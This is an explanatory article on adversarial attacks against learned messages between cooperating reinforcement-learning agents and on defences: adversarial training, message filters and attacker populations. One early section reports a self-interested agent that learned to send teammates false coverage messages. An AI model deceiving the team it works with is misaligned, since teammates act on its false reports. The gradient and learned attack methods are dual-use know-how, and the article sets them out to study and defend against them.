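# Adversarial training and smoothness regularization for robust communication between learning agents

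## How can a small change in a message mislead a team of learning agents?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots or vehicles, learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Each agent usually observes only part of its surroundings, so many systems let the agents exchange messages and learn what to send while they learn how to act. Messages improve coordination, but an attacker or a faulty sensor can change what an agent does by altering only the messages it receives. Adversarial training defends against this by exposing the agents to altered messages as they learn. Smoothness regularization, also applied during training, limits how sharply an agent's decision can change when its messages change slightly.

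### From observation to action

At each time step an agent receives an observation, such as the few grid cells around it. Its message encoder, a neural network, turns that observation or the agent's whole history into a message, usually a vector of numbers. The message travels over a channel to the other agents. On a team of N, an agent can receive N − 1 messages at once, so it aggregates them, for example by taking their average. A part of the agent's network called the receiver then combines the result with the agent's own observation and chooses an action.

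Many receivers choose actions using action values, or Q-values. An action's Q-value estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The receiver computes the Q-value of every available action and takes the action with the highest value.

Developers commonly train the team together and then let each agent act alone. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) calls this centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the agents can share experience and network parameters. If the channel is differentiable, the training algorithm can also pass the receiver's error back through the message into the sender's encoder. Nobody specifies what the numbers in a message mean, so the encoder and receiver converge on whatever code earns reward. Ordinary training does not constrain how the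 receiver responds to a vector slightly different from those the encoder produces.

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early demonstration that learned messages can harm a team. They trained cooperative agents in a grid world, replaced one with a self-interested agent, and trained that agent to maximize its own reward while the others' policies stayed fixed. In one task, six agents earned reward for entering cells that no agent had yet visited. The cooperative agents' average return fell from 67.1 to 45.6 when the self-interested agent could send messages, but only to 58.6 when it could not, so the messages account for more than half of the loss. In a path-planning task with 16 agents, the return fell from 29.1 to 8.9 with messages and to 28.0 without, so the messages account for nearly all of the loss.

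To find out what the newcomer was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. The cooperative agents' messages decoded to the cells they had actually covered, while the newcomer's decoded to false coverage, even though its reward had no term for harming other agents. In an environment where the agents did not compete for the same cells, the newcomer's messages made no difference to performance. When the cooperative agents resumed training alongside it, their returns recovered to 60.8 and 27.1. Blumenkamp and Prorok consider this on par with the original team, though the coverage figure is still six points lower.

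### The message-adversarial decision problem

That newcomer was a team member with its own aims. Later work mostly assumes an adversary that wants the team to fail. Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification*, give the setting a formal shape. The agents share a reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ that depends on the state of the world $s$ and on their joint action $\mathbf{a}$. Agent $i$ does not see $s$. It has its history $\tau_i$ and the messages $m_i$ that its teammates sent, and an adversary $v$ replaces those messages with altered ones, $\hat m_i = v(m_i)$, before they arrive. The agent therefore acts on

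$$a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid \tau_i, \hat m_i).$$

The adversary changes neither the world nor the reward, so all the damage has to pass through the actions. Xue and colleagues supply the adversary's goal, which is to minimize the team's expected return. Putting the two together, a team that prepares for the worst case has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big] \quad \text{with } v(m_i) \in \mathcal{B}(m_i),$$

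where $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards and $\mathcal{B}(m_i)$ is the set of messages that the adversary may substitute for $m_i$. The choice of this set matters a great deal. Yuan and colleagues remark that the problem becomes trivial if the adversary can alter messages without any bound, presumably because a receiver can then do no better than ignore them all and settle for the no-communication baseline, the performance of agents trained without messages.

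### A worked example

An invented case with round numbers shows how little it can take. A car approaches a junction and receives a message of two numbers, $m = (0.4, 0.6)$, from a car on the crossing road. With its own observation held fixed, the receiver computes

$$Q(\text{stop}) = 1 - m_1 + 2m_2, \qquad Q(\text{go}) = 1.7 + 2m_1 - 2m_2.$$

An attacker may shift each number by at most ε = 0.1.

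| Message | Q(stop) | Q(go) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6), as sent | 1.8 | 1.3 | stop |
| (0.5, 0.5), altered by the attacker | 1.5 | 1.7 | go |
| (0.5, 0.7), an equally large shift in another direction | 1.9 | 1.3 | stop |

Stopping beats going by $-0.7 - 3m_1 + 4m_2$, which equals 0.5 for the message as sent. The worst shift of 0.1 raises $m_1$ and lowers $m_2$, which reduces this lead by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, so the car goes instead of stopping. Any ε above 0.5/7, or about 0.07, is enough to flip the choice. The traffic has not changed, so going is still worth only 1.3, and the car loses 0.5 of expected return in this one step.

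Random noise of the same size is far less dangerous. If both shifts are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the choice flips about once in 24 tries. The difference grows with message length. Suppose a message has $d$ numbers, each with the same weight $w$ in the lead. A well-aimed shift moves the lead by $\varepsilon w d$, while independent uniform noise typically moves it by about $\varepsilon w\sqrt{d/3}$. For a message of 1,000 numbers, the well-aimed shift moves the lead roughly 55 times as far as the noise typically does.

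### How attackers find the shift

An attacker who knows the receiver's network can compute the direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a loss $L$ that rises as the receiver's original choice becomes less probable, computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to the message, and moves every number by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign:

$$\hat m = m + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_m L).$$

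In the example, this yields (0.5, 0.5) in a single calculation, which is exactly right because the action values are linear in the message. Real networks are nonlinear, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the message back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

Changing an agent's action does not always hurt the team, however, so an attack that aims only to change as many actions as possible can do little damage. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, attacked the messages that one agent received in a traffic-junction game, where agents can only stop or go and must avoid collisions. Without an attack, the team's reward was −1.33. One attack altered messages on about three quarters of the time steps and changed the victim's action every time, but the reward only fell to −1.48.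 Another attack, equally frequent, changed the action 63% of the time and lowered the reward to −18.3. Both used PGD, but the second used the size of the gradient to choose when to attack and which messages to alter, and its loss pushed the receiver towards the action with the lowest Q-value.

The same experiments show two limits on gradient attacks. First, some attacks raised the team's reward. In a navigation game, it rose from 1.56 to as much as 2.04 when the attacker acted on a quarter of the steps. Standen and colleagues attribute this to agents that had learned mediocre strategies, so their Q-values were a poor guide to what would lower the reward. Second, attacks did far less damage when agents learned to choose among four symbols than when they shared their raw observations. In a larger junction game, attacks took the reward from −28.2 to as low as −261.1 with raw observations, but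 only from −25.8 to −32.8 at worst with symbols. One likely reason is that symbols such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are a distance of 2 apart, and the attacker could move a message by a distance of only 1.

The remaining kind of attacker uses reinforcement learning. Xue and colleagues train a network that takes in a compromised agent's history, the messages it has received and the message it is about to send, and produces an altered message. The network's reward is the negative of the team's reward, and a penalty on the squared distance between the original and altered messages keeps the change modest. They train it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. Such an attacker can learn to cause harm that appears only many steps later, and it needs no access to the receiver's weights. However, Standen and colleagues point out that training takes far more computation than a gradient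 step, and that the resulting attacker works only against the system and environment it trained on.

### Two threat models

Studies of robust communication differ in which messages they let the adversary substitute, and most of the evidence falls under one of two assumptions.

Under *bounded perturbation*, the adversary may alter every channel, but each change must stay within a limit ε, measured in some norm. Yuan and colleagues use the maximum norm, so no single number in a message may change by more than ε. They argue that it is unrealistic to limit how many channels an attacker can reach, because in real conditions all channels may be disturbed.

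*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested a single attacking sender among simulated self-driving vehicles that shared the intermediate outputs of their neural networks to detect objects together. The attacker could change each number in its message by at most 0.1, and took one gradient step per video frame, starting from the previous frame's perturbation. With two vehicles, average precision (a detection score with a maximum of 100) fell from 82.19 to 7.55. Uniform noise within the same bounds had no effect, as the arithmetic above would suggest. More honest senders weakened the attack, and with six vehicles the score fell from 92.94 to 76.18.

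Those figures assume that the attacker knows the victim's network. When Tu and colleagues computed the perturbation on a substitute network, the two-vehicle score barely changed, to 81.31. It fell to 72.45 when they trained the substitute to imitate messages intercepted from the victim's channel. Their task is perception and involves no reinforcement learning, so it shows how fragile a learned message can be but not how a sequence of bad decisions adds up. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) still counts shared perception messages as an attack surface and lists newer defences that try to identify suspicious senders, some by comparing the results from random subsets of teammates.

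Under *arbitrary corruption of C messages*, the adversary controls only C of the channels but can send anything those channels allow. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, assume that C is less than half of the N − 1 messages an agent receives, since an attacker needs resources to take over each channel. They object to small perturbation budgets because many realistic attacks are large in any norm. For example, replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and the two versions may be numerically far apart.

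In FoodCollector, a game used by Sun and colleagues, nine agents each search for food of their own colour. An agent that sees a teammate's food sends that teammate eight numbers between −1 and 1, which give its own location and the relative position of the food. The simplest attacker sets each number to 1 or −1 at random, while a stronger one learns its messages with PPO. Against strong learned attackers, agents without a defence sometimes earned less than agents that had never had messages. However, Sun and colleagues trained these attackers to minimize the reward of one victim. The team's reward is the average over all nine agents, who affect one another only through messages, so a victim's loss lowers the team's reward by only a ninth as much. This makes the attack a weaker test of team failure than the one used by Xue and colleagues.

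Success under one assumption is little evidence of success under the other. A receiver that withstands a shift of 0.1 on every channel has no protection against a single message that jumps from −1 to 1. Sun and colleagues' defence, the ablated message ensemble (AME), takes a majority or median decision over many small subsets of the messages. Its guarantee requires enough subsets that the attacker has not touched, and there are none if the attacker changes every message slightly.

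## How are agents trained against perturbed messages?

Adversarial training adds an attacker to the training loop. The attacker finds message changes that hurt the team, and the agents must learn to earn reward while acting on the altered messages.

### One training step

Tu and colleagues, whose simulated vehicles detect objects from shared features, write the goal as a minimax problem. Let $F$ be the message encoder, $G$ the receiver, $x_j$ what vehicle $j$ senses, $y$ the correct detections and $\theta$ the parameters of the whole model. Vehicle $i$ is the compromised sender, and training solves

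$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(G(F(x_0),\dots,F(x_i)+\delta,\dots,F(x_N)),\,y\big).$$

The inner maximization searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ most, and the outer minimization adjusts $\theta$ to keep the loss low under that change. Reinforcement learning has no correct answer $y$, so the negative of the team's return replaces the loss.

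Neither problem has an exact solution for a large network, so training approximates both, a little at a time:

1. The agents observe their surroundings, and their encoders produce messages.
2. The attacker proposes a change $\delta$ to one or more messages. It computes $\delta$ from a gradient or samples it from a network of its own.
3. The training program projects $\delta$ into the budget. For the maximum norm this means clipping each number, so with ε = 0.1 a proposed change of (0.25, −0.04) becomes (0.1, −0.04).
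4. The receivers choose actions using the altered messages, and the environment returns a reward.
5. After a batch of such steps, the learning algorithm updates the agents. If the attacker has its own network, the algorithm updates that too, with the sign of the reward reversed.

The second step is harder for reinforcement learning than for perception. A detection loss is a differentiable function of the message, so an attacker can follow its gradient to increase the loss. The return in reinforcement learning also depends on how the environment responds to the agents' actions, and a training program usually cannot differentiate that response. Gradient attackers therefore optimize a quantity they can compute within a single time step. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) gives two such objectives. The attacker can minimize the probability that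 the receivers choose their best action, or it can maximize the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between a receiver's action distributions before and after the perturbation.

Both targets reward the attacker for changing decisions, whether or not the new decisions are harmful. Standen and colleagues argue that an attacker should consider an attack's impact as well as its chance of success when deciding when to attack. Agents trained against an attacker that ignores impact may spend much of their training on harmless changes.

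### Which networks learn from the altered messages

In Tu and colleagues' objective, $\theta$ includes the parameters of both the encoder and the receiver. During the update, $\delta$ is held constant, so the gradient passes back through $F(x_i)+\delta$ into the encoder. Other designs update only the receiver, or freeze both networks and train a separate filter between them.

A team whose encoder can adapt can also become robust by changing the code. In the invented junction example (the calculation comes from none of the studies), the score for stopping exceeds the score for going by $-0.7 - 3m_1 + 4m_2$. This lead is 0.5 for the message (0.4, 0.6), and a shift of 0.1 per number can reduce it by up to 0.7, enough to reverse the decision. If the encoder learns to send numbers twice as large, (0.8, 1.2), and the receiver halves its weights, the lead is still 0.5, but the same shift can reduce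 it by at most 0.35, so the car still stops as it should.

Whether larger messages count as real robustness depends on the channel. On a radio link with a fixed level of interference, a stronger signal helps. If the channel limits message size, or the attacker's budget grows with it, the benefit disappears. A budget of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the messages are after training. With a frozen encoder, the receiver has fewer options, but it can rely less on messages or check them against its own observation and what other senders report.

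### Gradient perturbation of shared features

Tu and colleagues tested adversarial training in two settings. In the first, two to seven cameras view four to eight synthetic objects on a table, as a fleet of drones might. Each agent computes features from its image and depth measurements, and the receiver averages the features from all viewpoints and then predicts three-dimensional boxes around the objects. In the second, vehicles exchange features computed from laser scans and combine them with a graph neural network, which passes information between connected nodes.

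The attacker generated a new perturbation for every training sample, with full knowledge of the model. The attack budget was again 0.1 per number. The attacker took 15 gradient steps per scene in the camera setting and one per frame in the vehicle setting. The scores are average precision, as before.

| Setting | Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Ordinary | 66.33 | 0.62 |
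| Cameras | Adversarial | 67.29 | 66.00 |
| Vehicles | Ordinary | 82.19 | 7.55 |
| Vehicles | Adversarial | 82.60 | 83.44 |

Adversarial training removed nearly all of the damage, and the clean scores rose slightly. In the last row, however, the retrained vehicles scored higher under attack than without it. A true worst-case attack would not raise the score, so 83.44 overstates the worst-case score by at least 0.84. The camera result is better evidence because that attacker took more steps and still caused a small amount of damage.

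The strength of an attack also depends on the loss the attacker uses. With two vehicles, an attacker that maximized the training loss lowered the original model's score to 20.8. Tu and colleagues' attack loss, which they designed around the way a detector discards overlapping boxes, lowered it to 7.55. Following the minimax formula literally therefore means training against a weaker attacker than the best one available.

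Honest senders give some protection even without adversarial training. If a receiver averages $n$ messages, a shift of ε in one of them moves the average by only ε/$n$. With plain averaging, the score under attack was 0.90 for two vehicles, 12.93 for four and 41.77 for six, including the attacker. The graph network scored 52.31 with four vehicles, and replacing its averages with medians raised that to 67.70. But the median discards information, and with six vehicles it lowered the score without an attack from 92.94 to 90.75.

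Dilution explains only part of this. The score was 7.55 with one attacker among two vehicles and 35.13 with three coordinated attackers among six, although attackers made up half the group in both cases. This is probably because three honest vehicles see more of the scene than one.

Tu and colleagues also varied the number of attackers in training and testing, with four vehicles in total:

| Attackers in training | None at test | 1 at test | 2 at test | 3 at test |
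|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.93 | 52.31 | 28.31 | 12.07 |
| 1 | 90.09 | 90.00 | 81.95 | 75.28 |
| 2 | 89.71 | 89.68 | 88.91 | 88.33 |
| 3 | 89.55 | 89.51 | 88.94 | 88.51 |

A model trained against one attacker lost about 15 points when three attacked. Training against three gave almost full protection against fewer attackers and lowered the clean score by 0.38 points. Tu and colleagues conclude that training has to cover a threat at least as great as the one expected. They give no error bars, so differences of a few tenths, including the gain in clean score from training against one attacker, could be due to chance.

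All the attackers in this table use the same method and budget. The results show that robustness carries over to fewer attackers, but not whether it carries over to a different kind of attack, such as one that replaces whole messages. Detection also doesn't involve a sequence of decisions, so an error in one frame does not change where the vehicles are in the next.

### Alternating training against a learned attacker

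An attacker trained with reinforcement learning can take such later consequences into account. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to train agents against such an attacker. The paper studies only single agents whose observations are perturbed, but the method carries over to messages because a message is one more input to the policy.

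Adversarial training relies on the learning problem that each side faces when the other is fixed. If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Its action is a perturbation, its reward is the negative of the agent's, and any standard algorithm can train it. If the attacker is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable problem because its observations may differ from the true state. The best policy for such a problem usually depends on the history as well as the latest observation.

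Zhang and colleagues therefore alternate between training the agent and training the attacker. In each round, they run the agent against the current attacker, record what happens, and update the agent once. They then hold the agent fixed, run it again, and update the attacker once with the reversed rewards. Both updates use PPO. The attacker's network outputs a change to the observation, which they clip to the budget.

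Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they trained the agent's policy and value estimates on the true state rather than the perturbed one. This is worth testing in multi-agent systems, because centralized training often gives the value network the true state and the trade-off may be different there.

Memory can help an agent withstand false observations, as a small grid world shows. An attacker that reports the agent's position as a neighbouring cell can repeatedly drive it into traps, even though the agent uses a lookup table and has no neural network that could be overly sensitive. Zhang and colleagues computed an agent policy with eight memory states against the same attacker, and it earned nearly the full reward. Part of the weakness therefore lay in the original policy, and making a network's output change more gradually would not have removed it.

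They tested the full method on four simulated robots that learn to move. They attacked each agent in six ways, including with hundreds of separately trained attackers, and kept its lowest average return across the attacks. They trained 21 agents for each entry and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no memory | 636 | 1086 | −872 | −660 |
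| Against an older gradient attack, no memory | 291 | 733 | −672 | 447 |
| Alternating, no memory | 976 | 2213 | 33 | 2170 |
| Ordinary, with memory | 784 | 1259 | −513 | −886 |
| Alternating, with memory | 1224 | 3219 | 716 | 2485 |

Training against the older gradient attack worked poorly. On Hopper and Walker2d, it produced agents that did worse under the strongest attack than agents with no robust training. Training against the learned attacker helped on all four robots, and it helped most when the agent had memory, although memory alone did little.

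Agents trained this way still lose much of their reward under attack. The Ant agent with memory and alternating training earned 5612 without an attack and 716 under the strongest one. Adding a smoothness penalty raised its reward under that attack to 3765, which suggests that the two defences address different weaknesses. Some of the gains also vary widely across episodes, such as the HalfCheetah reward of 2170, which has a standard deviation of 2097.

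### Why random noise is a weaker exercise

Training an attacker is expensive, and adding random noise to every message costs almost nothing. A Taylor expansion shows what the cheaper method leaves out. (This is textbook calculus applied to messages and comes from none of the studies.) Suppose the loss is a smooth function of the message and ε is small. Independent uniform noise between −ε and ε gives an expected loss of

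$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(m+\delta)\approx \mathcal{L}(m)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{6}\sum_k \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_k^2},$$

whereas the worst perturbation gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(m+\delta)\approx \mathcal{L}(m)+\varepsilon\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_k}\right|.$$

Under random noise, the effects of the loss's slopes cancel on average because a shift up is as likely as a shift down. Training on noise therefore discourages curvature but does almost nothing directly to reduce the slopes, which a gradient attacker exploits. Worst-case training penalizes every slope in proportion to ε.

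When the receiver chooses among discrete actions, noise could still help by occasionally pushing the receiver across a decision boundary, but this becomes rare as messages get longer. With 1,000 equally weighted numbers, as in the earlier comparison, the effect of noise would have to be about 27 standard deviations from its mean to reach even half the effect of the worst shift, which would practically never happen in training.

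Zhang and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They attacked ordinary agents with uniform noise and with their learned attacker, using the same budget for both:

| Robot | Numbers in the observation | No attack | Uniform noise | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3167 | 2101 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4472 | 3007 | 1086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7117 | 5486 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 5687 | 5261 | −872 |

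Noise substantially reduced the returns of the robots with short observations, and Hopper lost a third of its return. Ant, which has the longest observation, lost only 7% to noise, but the learned attacker made its return negative. This pattern is consistent with the arithmetic, although four robots with different budgets do not cleanly isolate the effect of observation length.

These figures compare noise and learned perturbations as attacks. Testing the claim about training would require an experiment in which agents train on noise and then face a strong attacker. None of the papers by Tu, Zhang, Xue and their respective colleagues reports one. The closest evidence is the poor result of training against the older gradient attack, which shows that training against a weak attacker can leave an agent vulnerable. The case against training on noise rests on the mathematics and this indirect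 evidence. For a team that faces only random faults in its channel, training on noise with the right distribution may be enough.

### Training as a zero-sum game

Agents trained against a strong learned attacker may learn to beat that one attacker and little else. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* that existing adversarial training for teams often overfits to the perturbations it uses. They study perturbed observations, and propose a randomized attacker to reduce the overfitting. Xue and colleagues (2022) had earlier addressed a similar problem with messages by keeping old opponents in training.

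Their defence adds a message filter to the channel without changing the trained team. In the filter, an anomaly detector estimates the probability that each message needs repair, and a reconstructor replaces the messages the detector selects with estimates of the originals. Records of which messages the attacker altered, and of their original contents, are available during training, so both can be used as labels. The detector also learns from the team's reward through PPO.

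The filter worked well against the attacker it trained with. In a traffic-junction game, the attack lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. In a harder version, the rate fell from 94.9% to 88.8% and the filter raised it to 93.2%, though with a 95% confidence interval of about eight points either side. When Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and let the attacker train again, the team's return in a predator–prey game fell by around 30% in one version and 20% in another.

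To prepare the filter for an attacker that adapts, they treat training as a zero-sum game, in which whatever the team gains the attacker loses. Their method, ℜ-MACRL, keeps a set of filters and a set of attackers. A small example with invented returns shows why a set can be better than its best member:

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Filter 2 | 6 | 9 |

Filter 1 guarantees the team only 4, and filter 2 guarantees 6. A defender that picks filter 1 a third of the time and filter 2 otherwise earns 7.33 on average against either attacker. The attacker's best reply is to choose A five times in nine, which holds the team to the same 7.33. This pair of mixtures is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing only its own mixture.

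The equilibrium covers only the policies in the table, and a new attacker might still do better. ℜ-MACRL therefore extends the table using a method called policy-space response oracles:

1. Measure the team's return for every pairing of a filter with an attacker.
2. Compute the equilibrium mixtures for that table.
3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of filters, and a new filter against the mixture of attackers.
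4. Add both to the table, measure the missing pairings and compute new mixtures.
5. Stop when the newly trained policies are already in the table, or at a set number of rounds.

PPO trains each new policy to approximate a best response to all the policies the other side currently uses. Old attackers stay in the table, so a filter that can no longer handle one of them scores worse. The final defence is a mixture of filters. The attackers in the table form a small population, though the method is not designed to make them diverse.

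Xue and colleagues compared this mixture with a single filter trained in the ordinary way. They tested three communication systems: CommNet, which averages messages; TarMAC, which weights them by relevance; and NDQ, which minimizes communication. The figures are expected team returns with one attacker, with 95% confidence intervals over five training runs.

| System and task | Single filter | Mixture from the game |
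|---|---|---|
| CommNet, predator–prey without penalty | 40.74 ± 0.23 | 41.75 ± 0.00 |
| CommNet, predator–prey with penalty | 31.91 ± 0.94 | 35.38 ± 1.28 |
| TarMAC, easy traffic junction | −4.24 ± 0.08 | −4.08 ± 0.04 |
| TarMAC, hard traffic junction | −9.80 ± 0.08 | −9.33 ± 0.29 |
| NDQ, StarCraft II with three allied units | 11.32 ± 0.15 | 12.36 ± 0.26 |
| NDQ, StarCraft II with a scout and two fighters | 16.33 ± 0.54 | 17.70 ± 0.16 |

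The game improved on the single filter's return in every row, by a modest 2% to 11%, and no pair of intervals overlaps. The evidence is weaker with two attackers. For CommNet without the penalty, the mixture earned 41.64 ± 1.90 against 41.25 ± 1.21 for the single filter, and the intervals overlap both with and without the penalty.

Most of the protection seems to come from the filter. In both traffic-junction tasks, the single filter recovered about 73% of the success rate lost to the attack, without the game. The filter needed both its detector and its reconstructor, since the defence worked poorly when Xue and colleagues replaced either one with a random substitute. The protection can't be divided exactly between filter and game, because the comparison of returns doesn't include an undefended team. Those returns also don't match the earlier attack experiment. If the 40% fall in predator–prey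 ended at a return of 23, where Xue and colleagues froze the attacker, the unattacked team earned about 38, less than either defended team in the first row of the comparison.

The published comparison also omits the test that revealed the single filter's weakness, in which a new attacker trains against a fixed defence. The game should make such an attacker less effective, since every round already trains one. But PPO may not find the best response, and the loop may stop before the most damaging attack is added to the table.

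## Does training against many different attackers generalize better?

Training against several attackers usually protects a team better against new ones than training against a single attacker does. The size of the benefit depends on the task, and most of it can vanish when the new attack differs in kind from those used in training.

### How a team overfits to one attacker

A team that always faces the same attacker can learn to undo that attacker's changes while the team still depends just as much on its own messages. In the invented junction example, the attacker changes the warning from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5), which lowers the lead of stopping over going from 0.5 to −0.2. If the attacker makes the same shift every time, the receiver can learn to add 0.7 to the lead, and the car stops again.

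Suppose (0.6, 0.4) means the road is clear, and another attacker shifts this message by 0.1 in the opposite direction, which also gives (0.5, 0.5). The original receiver still has a lead of −0.2 and correctly keeps driving. The retrained receiver has a lead of 0.5 and stops unnecessarily, so training against the first attacker has made it vulnerable to the second.

Training against both attackers would rule out this shortcut, but a receiver that relies on the message alone still could not withstand both attacks, because they turn opposite original messages into the same altered one. The team would also have to send messages that lie further apart, or the receiver would have to check them against its own observation.

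Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) studied the problem in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, using single simulated robots and adversaries that add forces to the robot's actions. Their example is a robot walking east in a wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from one side, the robot learns to lean that way and may topple when the wind drops. An adversary that draws a new random gust at every step helps little, because the gusts cancel on average. The robot needs to train in a steady wind from a side it cannot predict. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained several adversaries and picked one at random for each episode.

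To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs. Agents trained against one adversary did well against it but badly against those from other runs, although all the adversaries had the same powers. Agents trained against three generally still did well after the swap. The three adversaries might have been weaker, so the researchers also changed the robots' friction in ways the agents had not met in training. On the one-legged Hopper, the average reward in this test was 472 for agents trained with no adversary, 913 with one, 1598 with three and 1565 with five. On the four-legged Ant, the four averages were all between 2908 and 3272. The researchers suspect that large populations stop helping because each adversary gets a smaller share of a fixed amount of training.

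### MA3C: a population of message attackers

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, applied the idea to messages. Their method, MA3C, lets the attacker perturb every channel differently. In a team of N agents, each agent sends a message to N − 1 others, so an attacker that adds its own change to each of the $d$ numbers in every message needs

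$$N \times (N-1) \times d$$

outputs. For three agents and messages of four numbers, that makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24. One of the StarCraft teams in the experiments has 11 units and therefore 110 channels, which would need 440 outputs at the same message length.

A single network has trouble learning so many outputs, so MA3C divides them among N virtual attackers. Virtual attacker $i$ receives agent $i$'s observation and alters only the messages that agent $i$ sends. Each attacker has $(N-1) \times d$ outputs, which is 8 in the small team and 40 in the large one.

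The virtual attackers form a cooperative team whose shared reward is the negative of the real team's reward. They learn with a multi-agent version of TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. During training, two central networks estimate the attackers' future reward from the full state of the world and all the perturbations. This estimate is differentiable, so each attacker can follow a gradient to adjust its output towards long-term harm without differentiating the environment. On two tasks, the cooperating attackers did more damage than a single network that controlled all the outputs and learned from the same number of samples.

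One such group of N virtual attackers counts as one attacker in the population, which holds 20. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Run the team under each attacker and record ten episodes. An encoder network turns the episodes into vectors, whose average serves as the attacker's signature. The encoder learns by helping a second network predict what happens next in an episode.
2. Choose a quarter of the population at random and train each chosen attacker further against the current team, which produces five new attackers.
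3. Compare each new attacker with the most similar one in the population. If their signatures differ by more than a threshold, add the new attacker and remove the oldest. Otherwise, keep whichever of the two does more damage.
4. After ten rounds of this evolution, freeze the population and train the team, drawing one attacker at random for each episode.
5. Return to the first step. The whole cycle runs between 6 and 30 times, depending on the task.

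The signature describes how the team behaves under attack, so two attackers count as near-duplicates if they send the agents to the same wrong place, even if they alter different numbers.

Unlike the game-based ℜ-MACRL, MA3C discards its oldest attackers, so a team could forget how to handle them. It also samples attackers uniformly instead of by equilibrium weights, which trains the team for the average attacker in the population rather than the worst.

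### What the population and the diversity rule contribute

Yuan and colleagues tested MA3C on tasks where agents need information from one another. In Hallway, agents start at random positions in separate corridors and must reach the goal at the same moment. In two StarCraft maps, an Overseer starts near the enemy, and its allies must reach the enemy and win the fight. In Gold Panner, an agent that can see the gold must guide the others to it so they can all load it together.

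For the main test, they trained a new population of attackers and took four from each of five stages of its training. The table gives each team's average success rate against these 20 unseen attackers. The team in the "one attacker" column trained against a single evolving attacker and its earlier versions, and the team in the "no diversity" column trained against a population without the signature rule.

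| Task | Ordinary training | Random noise | One attacker | Population, no diversity | MA3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, two corridors | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Hallway, three corridors | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| StarCraft, Overseer and 2 Roaches | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| StarCraft, Overseer and 10 Banelings | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Gold Panner, 4 regions | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
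| Gold Panner, 9 regions | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

MA3C has or ties for the best score in every row, and its success rate without attacks stayed within 0.06 of the ordinary team's. The Baneling map is a weak test of the defences because the attack barely hurt even the ordinary team, which won 63% of its games when not attacked.

The noise column shows how teams trained on noise perform under learned attack, which the earlier studies did not test. In the three-corridor Hallway, the noise-trained team succeeded every time under the noise it had trained on but only 13% of the time under learned attack. In the smaller Gold Panner, its success rate fell from 88% to 41%. These results are direct evidence for what the Taylor expansion suggested about noise.

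The case for a population over a single attacker is weaker than Yuan and colleagues suggest. On the Roach map, MA3C beats the single attacker by 0.39, a large margin. In the two-corridor Hallway it leads by 0.28, but the single-attacker result has a standard deviation of 0.42 over five runs, so some teams must have done very well and others very badly. In Gold Panner, the two methods tie, and the population without the diversity rule does worse. The tied entries also have identical standard deviations in both versions of the task, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The MA3C figures also appear in another of the paper's tables, so any error is probably in the single-attacker row.

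Removing the diversity rule lowered the score in all six tasks, by 0.13 on the Roach map and in the smaller Gold Panner, where the runs varied little, and by 0.02 or less in two others. MA3C measures similarity with a transformer encoder. When the researchers replaced it with a simpler network that averages over time steps, the Gold Panner scores fell to 0.73 and 0.70, close to those without any diversity rule. Evolving the attackers also mattered, because a population of untrained attackers gave poor protection. Population size mattered least, and five attackers were enough in the smaller Gold Panner.

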